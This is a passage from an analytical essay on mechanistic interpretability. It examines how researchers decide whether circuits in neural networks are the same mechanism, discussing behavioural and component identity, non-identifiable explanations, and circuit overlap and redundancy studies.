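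Researchers also disagree about which objects to compare. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, list the objects that different studies treat as explanatory: neurons, features, circuits, the geometry of activity across many units, and the dynamics of that activity over time. They recommend treating the choice of object as a hypothesis. For example, when neuroscientists excluded the individually selective neurons from recordings of the prefrontal cortex, they could still decode the task variables from the remaining population. A researcher who looked only at selective neurons would have missed the information in the others.

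Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs and models, and revising the choice of object accordingly. They cite evidence that the algorithms of some circuits stay relatively consistent during training and across model sizes, even when the heads that carry them out change. Similarly, two separately trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, may find different features that occupy the same subspaces.

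This advice is sensible for finding generalisations but risky as a test of identity. Craver's point about abstraction implies that a researcher who moves to a more abstract level whenever a comparison fails will eventually find a match. The choice of level therefore needs a justification other than the match itself, such as correct predictions about interventions. Hu and colleagues provide part of that justification by asking researchers to specify the phenomenon precisely before choosing the object.

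Universality is the idea that separately trained models converge. Barez and colleagues call it weak when models converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, and strong when their internal representations converge as well. Saying that models "learn the same thing" could mean either. Recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support weak universality. The evidence for strong universality comes mostly from representational similarity scores, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

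### Trott's five axes

Trott asks what it means to say that circuits in two models are the same. He bases his approach on neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by their gene expression, function, timing and connections, even though biological networks vary widely in their mechanisms. He proposes five axes along which circuits might correspond, without claiming that the list is exhaustive.

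| Axis | What corresponds | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components meet the same functional definition, wherever they are | Heads that meet the definition emerge in models of various sizes |
| Positional | Components have the same absolute position (always layer 3) or relative position (halfway through) | They tend to have similar relative positions |
| Developmental | Components emerge at similar points in training | They follow similar trajectories |
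| Relational | Components interact with others in similar ways | They work with previous token heads |
| Configurational | Components occupy a particular region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Trott makes no claim |

Induction heads do well on this list, but the axes are less independent than they appear in the table. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token that came before it. The induction head then looks for a position whose mark matches the current token. In the earlier example, "Smith" carries the mark "Zadie", so at the second "Zadie" the head finds "Smith". Trott notes that this relation to other heads is part of the definition of an induction head. If we used the relation to decide which heads count as induction heads, it can't be further evidence that they are alike.

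The relation also explains part of the positional match, because an induction head has to come after its partner to read what the partner wrote, and so can't be in the first layer. Timing is independent of the definition but doesn't distinguish circuits well. Trott cites work in which several kinds of specialised circuit begin to form after roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens of training, so two circuits with quite different functions could match on the developmental axis.

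To apply the configurational axis, a researcher would have to find a region of weight space that induction heads in different models all occupy. Some differences in a head's weights don't affect its computation, so the researcher would have to remove those before comparing the weights.

The case for treating induction heads as one type therefore rests mainly on their function. Trott thinks this function is a good candidate for generalisation, partly because it concerns token sequences, which language models work on, and partly because tracking these sequences helps predict the next token, which is what the models are trained to do. By contrast, "refusal" is a human category. Two researchers might reasonably disagree about whether an evasive answer is a refusal, and therefore about which components perform the function.

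### Is function enough?

Trott considers the objection that function is sufficient to establish circuit identity, so the other four axes are unnecessary. He agrees that function is the minimal standard, calling it "probably the only strictly necessary axis" for saying that two circuits implement the same function. He sees the other axes as additional ways to organise similarities and differences. Learning that two circuits have the same function but emerge at different times is informative, especially if the delay goes with some other difference between the models, such as size. A match on several axes might also make us more confident that two circuits are the same.

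The reply is reasonable but doesn't settle the question of identity. Saying that two circuits must match in function to implement the same function is close to a tautology. The objector claimed that matching in function is enough to make two circuits the same. Trott accepts that multiple realisation is common, so he needs another axis to separate circuits that share a function but work differently, and he doesn't say which axis that is.

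The role of the extra axes is also unclear. Similar timing could be evidence that two circuits have the same organisation, much as similar symptoms are evidence of the same disease, or it could be part of what makes them the same. If it is only evidence, a circuit that formed late could still turn out to be the same mechanism when examined directly, but if it is part of what makes them the same, that circuit couldn't be fully the same however closely its workings matched. Trott suggests both views, since he writes of increased confidence in identity and also of circuits being more "mechanistically similar" when their development matches.

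The evidential reading seems better to us for most purposes, because how a circuit formed does not by itself change what it does now or how it would respond to an intervention. Models can also be more alike on one axis than on another. In Trott's experiment on a simpler kind of attention head, when the heads emerged was more consistent across models than where they emerged.

Trott also replies to three people who might doubt that the question matters:

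- A critic might say that interpretability only aims to describe individual models. He answers that the field does seem to want general findings, and quotes Olah and colleagues' hope for a "periodic table of visual features". If nothing recurred, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.
- Another might expect automated tools to map each new model from scratch, so that nobody needs to generalise. Trott answers that researchers would then have a large number of circuits and would need a vocabulary for describing how they resemble one another.
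- A third might point out that most developers don't release models trained from several random seeds, or intermediate checkpoints from training. Trott accepts that this makes generalisation hard to investigate, but notes that some open model families do include them, and that a study of position or relations doesn't need checkpoints.

The second reply is the most relevant here. Automation could make finding circuits much less work, but it would also multiply the pairs of circuits that someone could compare for sameness.

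### What philosophers have contributed

Several philosophers have applied the new mechanists' ideas to neural networks, but they mostly discuss what makes an explanation good rather than when two mechanisms are the same.

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by uncovering their functional organisation. They define this as the organised activities of the functionally relevant components, which may be single neurons or distributed structures. Their main example is a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects curves. It spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, yet the researchers who found it could summarise it in a few sentences: simple filters combine into rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which combine into curves.

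To test that summary, one of the researchers built a curve detector by setting a network's weights by hand, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original. Kästner and Crook think this severe test gives good reason to accept the account of the circuit. The test also relies on a judgement of sameness. The hand-built circuit counts as a reconstruction because it builds curves from the same kinds of feature in the same order and gives similar responses, even though a person chose its weights. Kästner and Crook do not turn this judgement into a general rule. They argue that findings may transfer between models because systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar functions, which is a reason to expect sameness but doesn't define it.

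Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, comes closer to an identity criterion. He repeats Machamer and colleagues' rule for individuating mechanisms and applies its terms to networks. In an image classifier, the process starts with an input image and finishes with a probability for each category. The entities include neurons and filters, and the activities include sliding the filters over the image and merging their outputs. He uses the rule to argue that networks have mechanistic structure, not to compare networks. If we used it to compare them at this level of description, any two classifiers with the same architecture would count as having the same mechanism, even before training. A useful comparison would have to list the components that training produced, such as curve detectors, and we would again have to decide how finely to describe them.

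Rabiza argues that networks are functional mechanisms, which we can describe without reference to what they are made of. He is answering the possible objection that a network isn't a genuine mechanism because it is a mathematical abstraction that leaves out the physical parts of the computer. His view implies that a trained network keeps the same functional mechanism when it moves from one kind of chip to another, at least where speed doesn't matter. It doesn't settle whether two networks with different weights have the same mechanism.

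Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that each network has one true decomposition into parts. They argue that mechanisms are nested at many levels, none of them uniquely mechanistic, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is a standard for judging explanations, and whether two mechanisms count as the same still depends on the chosen decomposition, as it did for neurons.

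They also distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal component that carries information, from its content, which is what the information is about. This distinction clears up some disputes about sameness, because researchers use "feature" for both. If two models both represent whether a sentence is positive, one with a single neuron and the other with a direction across many neurons, then "the two models have the same feature" is true if "feature" means content but false if it means vehicle.

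Trott cites two 2025 papers by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi on the need to refine what counts as an explanation in interpretability. One proposes a framework of explanatory virtues, or qualities that make one explanation better than another. These virtues could help a researcher choose between two accounts of one circuit, but two equally good explanations might describe the same mechanism or different ones.

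### What is missing, and whether it matters yet

Interpretability researchers have usable definitions of a mechanism, standards for good explanations, and a list of ways circuits can resemble each other. But they have no agreed rule for judging whether two mechanisms are the same, one that specifies which differences count and how large they have to be. Individual papers propose such rules, but the rules vary in which differences they ignore.

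One might reply that a young science doesn't need this yet. Trott notes, as do Williams and colleagues, that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has not settled on shared concepts and methods. Kästner and Crook argue that forming new concepts is an ordinary part of scientific discovery, so missing concepts are no reason to stop. Neuroscience is an encouraging precedent. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists began with broad questions, such as how the brain recognises objects, and only gradually separated what neurons represent from how populations of neurons organise, transform and read out that information. They made discoveries throughout, but also had to revise early ideas, such as the proposal that single selective cells explain how the brain represents objects.

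We find this reply convincing for research on a single model. Wang and colleagues could discover what the Name Mover Heads do in GPT-2 small without a theory of when another model has the same heads. The reply is less convincing for claims that compare mechanisms, because those claims depend on which differences count. But researchers can make such claims before the field agrees on a general rule, as long as they state what would count as a difference before running the comparison.

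## Why identical behaviour does not fix the mechanism

The simplest rule for comparing mechanisms ignores everything except behaviour: two mechanisms are the same if they give the same output for every input. This rule, which we can call behavioural identity, is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, needs no cutoff, and doesn't require anyone to look inside a network. The argument against it has three premises:

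1. If behavioural identity is the right criterion, any two systems that compute the same function have the same mechanism.
2. Two systems can compute the same function through different intermediate steps that respond differently to the same intervention.
3. Systems that differ in this way have different mechanisms.

If the last two premises are true, two systems can compute the same function by different mechanisms, so behavioural identity is the wrong criterion for mechanism identity. The first premise only spells out what the criterion means, and a small example from logic establishes the second premise.

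### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", is a function of two bits that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Writing $\wedge$ for "and", $\vee$ for "or" and $\neg$ for "not", here are two formulas for it:

$$(a \vee b) \wedge \neg(a \wedge b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (a \wedge \neg b) \vee (\neg a \wedge b).$$

The first formula has the intermediate gates $p = a \vee b$ and $q = a \wedge b$, and outputs 1 when $p$ is on and $q$ is off. The second has the gates $r = a \wedge \neg b$ and $s = \neg a \wedge b$, and outputs 1 when either is on.

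| $a$ | $b$ | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | $s$ | Output of both formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas agree on all four inputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. But the gates $p$ and $q$ each have the same value for 01 as for 10, while $r$ and $s$ each have different values for these two inputs. Between 00 and 11, $p$ and $q$ change value and $r$ and $s$ don't. Swapping the names 0 and 1 can't remove this difference, because a gate that has the same value for two inputs still does after the swap.

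An interchange intervention with 00 as the base input and 11 as the donor also distinguishes the two formulas. In the first, overwriting $p$ with its donor value gives $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, which changes the output from 0 to 1. In the second, $r$ and $s$ are 0 for both inputs, so overwriting them with their donor values changes nothing.

Interpretability researchers study mechanisms largely to predict how a system will respond to changes inside it. Someone could still reject the third premise and hold that a mechanism is just the function it computes, much as one could hold that insects and humans share a vision mechanism. Researchers would then need another word for whatever explains how the system responds to internal changes.

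Computer scientists also distinguish a function from the method of computing it. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) gives the example of finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. A fast algorithm and an exhaustive search give the same answers but work in clearly different ways. In an earlier paper with the same title, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) agree that computing the same function does not make two algorithms the same, but argue that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

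Blass and colleagues give the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the smaller number and the remainder, so that 48 and 18 become 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, and the answer is 6. Another version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and takes four steps to get from 48 and 18 to 6 and 6. Blass and colleagues think it is debatable whether these are the same algorithm. If a simple machine carries out each division by repeated subtraction, any difference between them disappears. So even if identical behaviour does not make two algorithms the same, it is still unclear how much their intermediate steps must differ for them to count as different algorithms.

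Networks with identical behaviour can also differ in their overall layout. He et al. compare two small noisy systems. In one, each of four units reads the other three and computes, with some errors, whether an odd number of them are on. The other is a chain in which each unit imperfectly copies the one before it. The input is the state of the first unit, and the experimenter reads the output two steps later. In the first system, the input reaches the output through all three other units, whose starting values each count twice and so cancel. In the chain, the input travels along a single path.

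He and colleagues chose the noise levels so that the output matches the input equally often in both systems, about 58% of the time. No amount of input–output data at this delay favours either system. If the experimenter also records one interior unit, about 17 trials are enough on average to favour the correct system by 20 to 1, and recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. The match in behaviour holds only at the chosen delay, so other external tests might still distinguish the two systems. The XOR formulas, by contrast, match completely if we ignore how long each takes.

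### Counting the explanations of one network

Looking inside a network gives researchers more evidence than observing its behaviour, but that evidence may still fit more than one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether an explanation that passes the field's usual tests is the only one that does. They borrow identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine it uniquely.

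Méloux and colleagues use "explanation" to mean an account of what algorithm the network implements and where in the network each step happens. Two explanations can therefore conflict by assigning the computation to different parts of the network or by assigning different operations to the same part. They describe two strategies for finding explanations.

- A "where-then-what" search starts with the circuit. Researchers look for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret what its neurons compute. The circuit has to match the network's outputs, and the interpretation has to match the circuit's activations consistently.
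- A "what-then-where" search starts with the algorithm. Researchers propose one, such as an XOR formula, and look for places in the network that play the role of its variables. They test each proposed mapping by its interchange intervention accuracy.

Researchers usually stop when they have one good explanation. Méloux and colleagues instead tested every candidate explanation. They trained multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions such as XOR, and made the networks small enough for a computer to enumerate and test all the candidates.

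In one XOR network, the circuit-first search found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates, giving about 45,500 complete explanations. The algorithm-first search tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, so at least one of the algorithms fits the network in 80 or more ways. Across their experiments, Méloux and colleagues found that neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique under either strategy.

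Larger networks had more explanations. Between the smallest and largest sizes tested, the median count rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to about 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Networks still had multiple explanations when the training time was changed or noise was added. Training one network on several Boolean functions lowered the counts as the number of tasks rose to four, but the explanations still weren't unique. The counts possibly fell because a network that has to compute more functions has fewer spare neurons, and so fewer alternative ways to compute the same answer.

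These totals overstate the number of different mechanisms. Adding an idle neuron to a circuit that reproduces the behaviour may give another circuit that also reproduces it, and some interpretations may differ only in which activation values they label 0 and which 1. Still, one pair of explanations that really conflict is enough to make the explanation non-unique, and the XOR formulas show how two could conflict.

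The implications for large models are less clear. XOR has only four inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, whereas an explanation of a language model has to hold across an enormous variety of text. Real models are also much larger than these networks and perform many more tasks, and in the experiments size and number of tasks had opposite effects on the counts. Méloux and colleagues also searched part of a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 valid circuits, but nobody can enumerate every explanation of a large language model. Less complete searches do find several circuits for one behaviour, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), although *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports fewer alternatives when a model is confident of its answer.

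### No single mechanism, or one that the tests miss?

Two conflicting explanations of one network can both pass every test, either because the network has no single mechanism or because it has one that can't be distinguished with these tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a detailed example in which the tests miss something, using a network with two redundant paths. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is $Y = A \vee B$. Both nodes equal $X$, so $Y = X$.

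A researcher tests each possible circuit by setting the nodes outside it to 0. The output is correct if only $A$ remains, since then $Y = A = X$, and it is also correct if only $B$ remains or if both do. The test therefore accepts three circuits, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$, and rejects only the empty one. But we already know how this network works. It has two paths, and either one alone would produce the correct output.

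Intervening on $A$ and $B$ separately rules out the explanations that mention only one of them, leaving $\{A, B\}$. If the experimenter forces $A$ to be 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input is. The explanation that mentions only $B$ predicts that the output will still equal $X$, which is wrong when $X$ is 0. Likewise, forcing $B$ to be 1 refutes the explanation that mentions only $A$.

To generalise this, let $q$ be a question about the network, such as what it would output if someone forced $A$ to be 1, and let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over the questions we care about. The error of an explanation $e$ is

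$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(N), S_e(q))\big],$$

where $q(N)$ is the true answer for the network $N$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. When at least one candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can remove some of the perfect candidates but can never create new ones. Removing questions can only leave the set as it was or make it larger.

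In other cases there may be nothing for a further test to find. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electrical gate with two inputs, whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high means "true" and low means "false", the gate computes "and". If we reverse the labels, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or". The gate's physical behaviour doesn't favour either labelling, and Fresco and colleagues conclude that there may be no fact of the matter about which function it computes.

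This kind of indeterminacy has limits. A gate that computes "not" does so under both labellings, and any circuit built entirely from gates whose functions stay the same when the labels swap also keeps its function. Fresco and colleagues also think that investigators can often make progress by looking at neighbouring structures. In a neural network, for example, later neurons might make it more natural to treat a high activation as "true". But later neurons don't have to settle the labelling, because we can relabel an intermediate neuron and change the description of the next gate to compensate. In the first XOR formula, we could replace $q$ with its opposite, $q' = \neg(a \wedge b)$, and describe the output as $p \wedge q'$, but it would be strange to call this a second mechanism.

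So neither reading applies to every case of non-identifiability. Researchers who have a network's weights can compute what every neuron would do under any intervention, but they still have to work out which simpler algorithm correctly describes the neurons. If two explanations predict different results for some intervention, running it will show that at least one is at least partly wrong. If they predict the same result for every intervention, they may be two descriptions of the same mechanism.

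The claim that a network has no single mechanism is more plausible when every simple explanation of the network is wrong in some cases. Two simple algorithms might each match the network on 95% of interventions and fail on a different 5%. The network's neurons would still have a definite organisation, but there might be no fact about which of the two algorithms the network implements.

### Does an explanation need to be unique?

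Méloux and colleagues consider whether to stop expecting explanations to be unique. They accept that any explanation that predicts or controls a model's behaviour is good enough for those purposes, but think non-identifiability is a problem if interpretability is supposed to provide understanding.

We think that having several explanations for the same behaviour can be a problem for prediction and control as well. An engineer who believed that the mechanism of the network with two redundant paths was $\{A\}$ might try to disable the network by switching off $A$, but the output would not change. The explanation predicts the network's ordinary behaviour perfectly but fails as a guide to controlling it. Explanations that fit the same data can also give different predictions for new inputs. The pragmatic view is most convincing when someone has specified which predictions and kinds of control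 matter and has tested the explanation on them.

Another response is to choose the simplest explanation, for example the circuit with the fewest parts. Scientists often prefer simple theories, and this rule would eliminate circuits padded with idle neurons. But it didn't produce a unique answer in the experiments, because many conflicting circuits were both faithful and minimal, and the 159 mappings were already minimal. With two redundant paths, it leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied. Swapping $A$ and $B$ turns the network into itself, so no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break the tie. Worse, the preference for fewer parts excludes $\{A, B\}$, the only circuit that correctly predicts the effects of the interventions.

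*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes this failure to two sources of non-uniqueness. Underspecification occurs when the evidence is too weak to distinguish between the many models that fit it, as when a researcher trains a classifier to read a concept from a network's activations. Restricting attention to simpler models can help. Overdetermination occurs when the network contains several causes that are each enough to produce the behaviour, and the remedy is to test the network in more ways, typically with more targeted interventions.

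Stricter tests could rule out some explanations, and Méloux and colleagues list stronger constraints based on causal abstraction as one way forward. A test might require an explanation to predict the effects of interventions anywhere in the network, including on parts it doesn't mention. That would reject an explanation that mentioned only one of two redundant paths. The algorithm-first search already used interchange interventions and still found 159 mappings, so a causal test isn't enough. Also, a backup path in a large network may become active only in some contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it.

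Researchers could also require an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria, as in the inner interpretability framework that Méloux and colleagues point to. This should rule out explanations that pass one test by luck. Each new criterion can only narrow the set of explanations, but several might still remain, or none. The criteria would also need some justification beyond leaving a single explanation, since one could always do that by excluding candidates arbitrarily.

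Finally, non-uniqueness might be normal in science. Physicists can describe the same moving particle using either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics without concluding that one of them must be wrong. For a particle of mass $m$ at position $q$, with potential energy $V(q)$, the Lagrangian version starts from $L = \tfrac12 m\dot q^2 - V(q)$, a function of position and velocity $\dot q$. The Hamiltonian version starts from $H = p^2/2m + V(q)$, a function of position and momentum $p$. Perhaps two explanations of a neural network can coexist in the same way.

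The comparison may show less than it seems to, because the two versions may be formulations of one theory. *31 Lectures on Geometric Mechanics* (2024) proves that for such particles both are equivalent to Newton's equations, and one can translate between them using $p = m\dot q$. Philosophers of physics don't all agree that they are one theory. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) explains that people often treat agreement in empirical predictions as necessary for two theories to be equivalent, but only sometimes as sufficient.

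The two XOR formulas have no such translation between their intermediate steps. When $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, either $r$ or $s$ could be on, and when $r$ and $s$ are both 0, $p$ could be 0 or 1. If explanations of a network differ in this way, the example from mechanics gives no reason to regard them as equally correct.

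## Component identity: the same heads, neurons and connections

Component identity counts two mechanisms as the same when they use the same nodes and edges of the computational graph, meaning the same attention heads, MLPs or neurons, joined by the same connections. It is the most direct way to compare mechanisms when intermediate steps matter as well as outputs, because it compares the parts that carry out those steps. To apply it to two different models, researchers must first pair the components of one with those of the other, then check whether the pairing maps one mechanism's parts onto the other's.

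Within a single model, the strict version of component identity is an equivalence relation and needs no cutoff. Anyone with two lists of edges can check it in seconds. Identifying a mechanism by its components also shows an engineer which parts of the network to change to disable a behaviour, which a description of the algorithm doesn't do.

### Scoring the overlap

Two lists of edges rarely match exactly, so researchers score how much they overlap. The usual score is the Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union:

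$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose circuits $A$ and $B$ have four edges each and share two of them. Together they contain six different edges, so their Jaccard similarity is $J = 2/6 \approx 0.33$. If $B$ instead contains all four of $A$'s edges and twelve others, $J$ falls to $4/16 = 0.25$, even though $B$ now includes the whole of $A$. A low score can mean that two circuits use different parts or just that one is much bigger.

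The score should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for two IOI circuits with as few shared edges as possible, penalising the second search for reusing edges from the first. They found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, out of roughly 32,500. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the other every time. The two circuits share 96 edges, so $J$ is 4.1%, which Chen and colleagues call close to chance. By our arithmetic, two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is small but about double what chance predicts.

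Similarity scores depend on the search method too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models, using two automated methods that estimate how much each component affects the answer. Circuits found by different methods for the same task had a similarity of 0.23, while circuits found by one of the methods for different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. If these scores measured how similar mechanisms are, a model's mechanism for one task would be more like its mechanism for another task than like itself.

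### Pairing components across models

A head's position within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott pointed out, because swapping two heads along with their weights does not change the model's output. So it is meaningless to ask whether two models trained from different seeds both use the seventh head of layer 10.

The arbitrary numbering can affect results even within one model. ACDC, a common automated method, goes through the edges in order and removes each one that barely affects the output. Chen and colleagues shuffled the order in which it visited the heads of each layer. The resulting IOI circuits had about 353 edges on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

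To compare models, researchers need a pairing that doesn't rely on labels. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to learn one. They started with an importance score for each head and MLP in a small model, such as the 528 components of a Llama-3 model with about a billion parameters (1B). A matrix $W$ converts this list of scores, $s_S$, into predicted scores for the components of a larger model, of which the 3B version has 700:

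$$\hat{s}_L = s_S W.$$

To train the matrix $W$, they ran the larger model on a corrupted prompt that lacked the information needed for the answer. They then restored each component's normal activation to a degree set by its predicted score, and adjusted $W$ until the output came close to the normal one, with a penalty for restoring too much.

They tested the predictions by keeping more and more of the top-ranked components and measuring how much of the behaviour returned. An untrained matrix scored 0.25 on their summary measure. Matrices mapping the 1B model to the 3B model, trained on five tasks and tested on the sixth, averaged 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the 3B model. Shuffling the columns of a trained matrix removed most of the gain, and pairing components by relative depth did no better than the untrained matrix, which is good evidence that the learned correspondence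 matters.

Other pairs of models gave weaker results. Shao and colleagues report that, on a multiple-choice task, going from the 1B model to the 3B, their best predicted circuits recovered 103% of the score of a direct search. They recovered 50% from the 1B to the 8B, and 28% to 33% for three pairs of Qwen-2.5 models. The first figure is high partly because the direct search scored only 0.47 on the 3B model, compared with 1.02 on the 8B. The low figures also overstate the method's success, because they include what an untrained matrix achieves. For the smallest Qwen pair, training raised the score only 0.05 above that baseline, while the direct search scored 0.82 above it.

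Even a perfect recovery score would not establish component identity. Each predicted score combines the scores of many source components, so $W$ relates one set of components to another without pairing individual heads. Shao and colleagues also found that mapping from a larger model to a smaller one was often easier than the reverse, and identity can't depend on direction. Their results seem to support the weaker but still useful claim that knowing which parts of a small model matter helps predict which parts of a larger relative matter.

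### Parts with several jobs

The pairing problem doesn't arise when we compare two behaviours of one model. But a model may use the same parts to do different things.

Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples of a task. In the median case, 89% of the components in a single example's circuit belonged to a core that recurred in at least half of the examples. But the cores were not specific to their tasks. With one of the two search methods, ablating a task's own core lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's core did, and with the other the difference was 5.4 points.

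Individual neurons showed the opposite pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. An engineer relying on these circuits would have to choose between parts that many other tasks also need and neurons that cover little of what the model uses on any one input.

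A head can perform different computations even within one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which an IOI head keeps its general role but carries different internal signals for different sentence templates. Conversely, circuits that share few edges may do similar work. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) therefore compares tasks both by the edges their circuits share and by how well one task's circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on the other.

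### Jobs with several parts

Chen and colleagues compare the backup heads in GPT-2 small with what McGrath and colleagues (2023) called the hydra effect, in which another component compensates after an experimenter ablates a crucial head or layer.

According to component identity, the model has one mechanism before the ablation and a different one afterwards, because the parts are different. Counting the backup heads as part of the original mechanism would avoid this, but they do little until the main heads are ablated, and including everything that could take over might include much of the network. Backup heads also make it harder to identify the mechanism's parts. If ablating a head changes nothing because another head compensates, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the ablated head had no role.

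Chen and colleagues think that redundancy includes more than backup, and that their two IOI circuits are both active when the model runs normally. We doubt that the two circuits work independently. Removing the first circuit from the network reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, although over 90% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit behaves differently when the rest of the network is running.

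Some of their other results support the first possibility. Across 20 searches, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit and only 11 appeared in all of them. The intersection of many circuits is bound to be small, since even an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. More importantly, those 11 edges alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. Circuits with an overlap score near zero can therefore still share a core that gives the right answer in most cases.

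Ömer Tekin Yavuz looked for redundancy among neurons in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a pilot-scale study. The AI company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons made a language model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz selected groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. He used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. Copying in the neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone usually made the model prefer the answer to that step, which is "Simba" in this example.

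Changing a model's answer rarely required the full group of neurons. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it on their own in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

Yavuz found that the effects of the neurons roughly add up, so the existence of two separate sets that can each reverse the model's preference does not show that these models have two mechanisms for such questions. Suppose that each of 12 neurons reduces the model's preference for the right answer by one unit. If the preference starts at 3.5, any four neurons reverse it, and the group contains three separate sets that are each sufficient. If it starts at 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases. Yavuz's data fit this account, with separate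 sufficient subsets for 13 of the 15 questions where the preference was below 4 but only 4 of the 13 where it was higher, although he chose that dividing line after seeing some of the results.

He also found that whether neurons seem to belong to a mechanism can depend on the type of ablation. In an experiment on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so the model depended on a steady signal from them, and there was no evidence that they held information about any particular capital. A researcher who used only zero ablation could easily have concluded that these neurons recall the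 answer.

### Different circuits for one computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether a difference in parts indicates a difference in mechanism. It uses five language models from the openly available Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, the model sees five words, a sixth word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and has to produce the sixth. There were five conditions. Four used words from different bands, grouped by how common they were in the training data, and the fifth mixed the bands. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition in each model, on fresh examples each time, which gave 75 circuits.

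The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.385 between circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable, as it was in the other four models. Someone who extracted only one circuit per band would have seen much larger structural differences, and might have taken all of them as evidence that rare and common words have separate mechanisms.

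The researchers then tested what the differing edges do. They started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one, and measured accuracy on every band. These added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions performed at least 99% as well as the full circuits.

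They also swapped activations between prompts from different bands, at the position where the model answers. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swaps were in the last few layers, where the model may already have computed its answer, and two quite different computations could produce the same encoding.

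The result depends on whether a circuit is tested by its components or by its individual edges. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. When this lenient test was applied to the edges common to all conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when only those edges were kept, with the largest difference in the largest model. Under the lenient test, a small common core appears to explain almost everything, which can obscure the fact that many different sets of edges can complete it.

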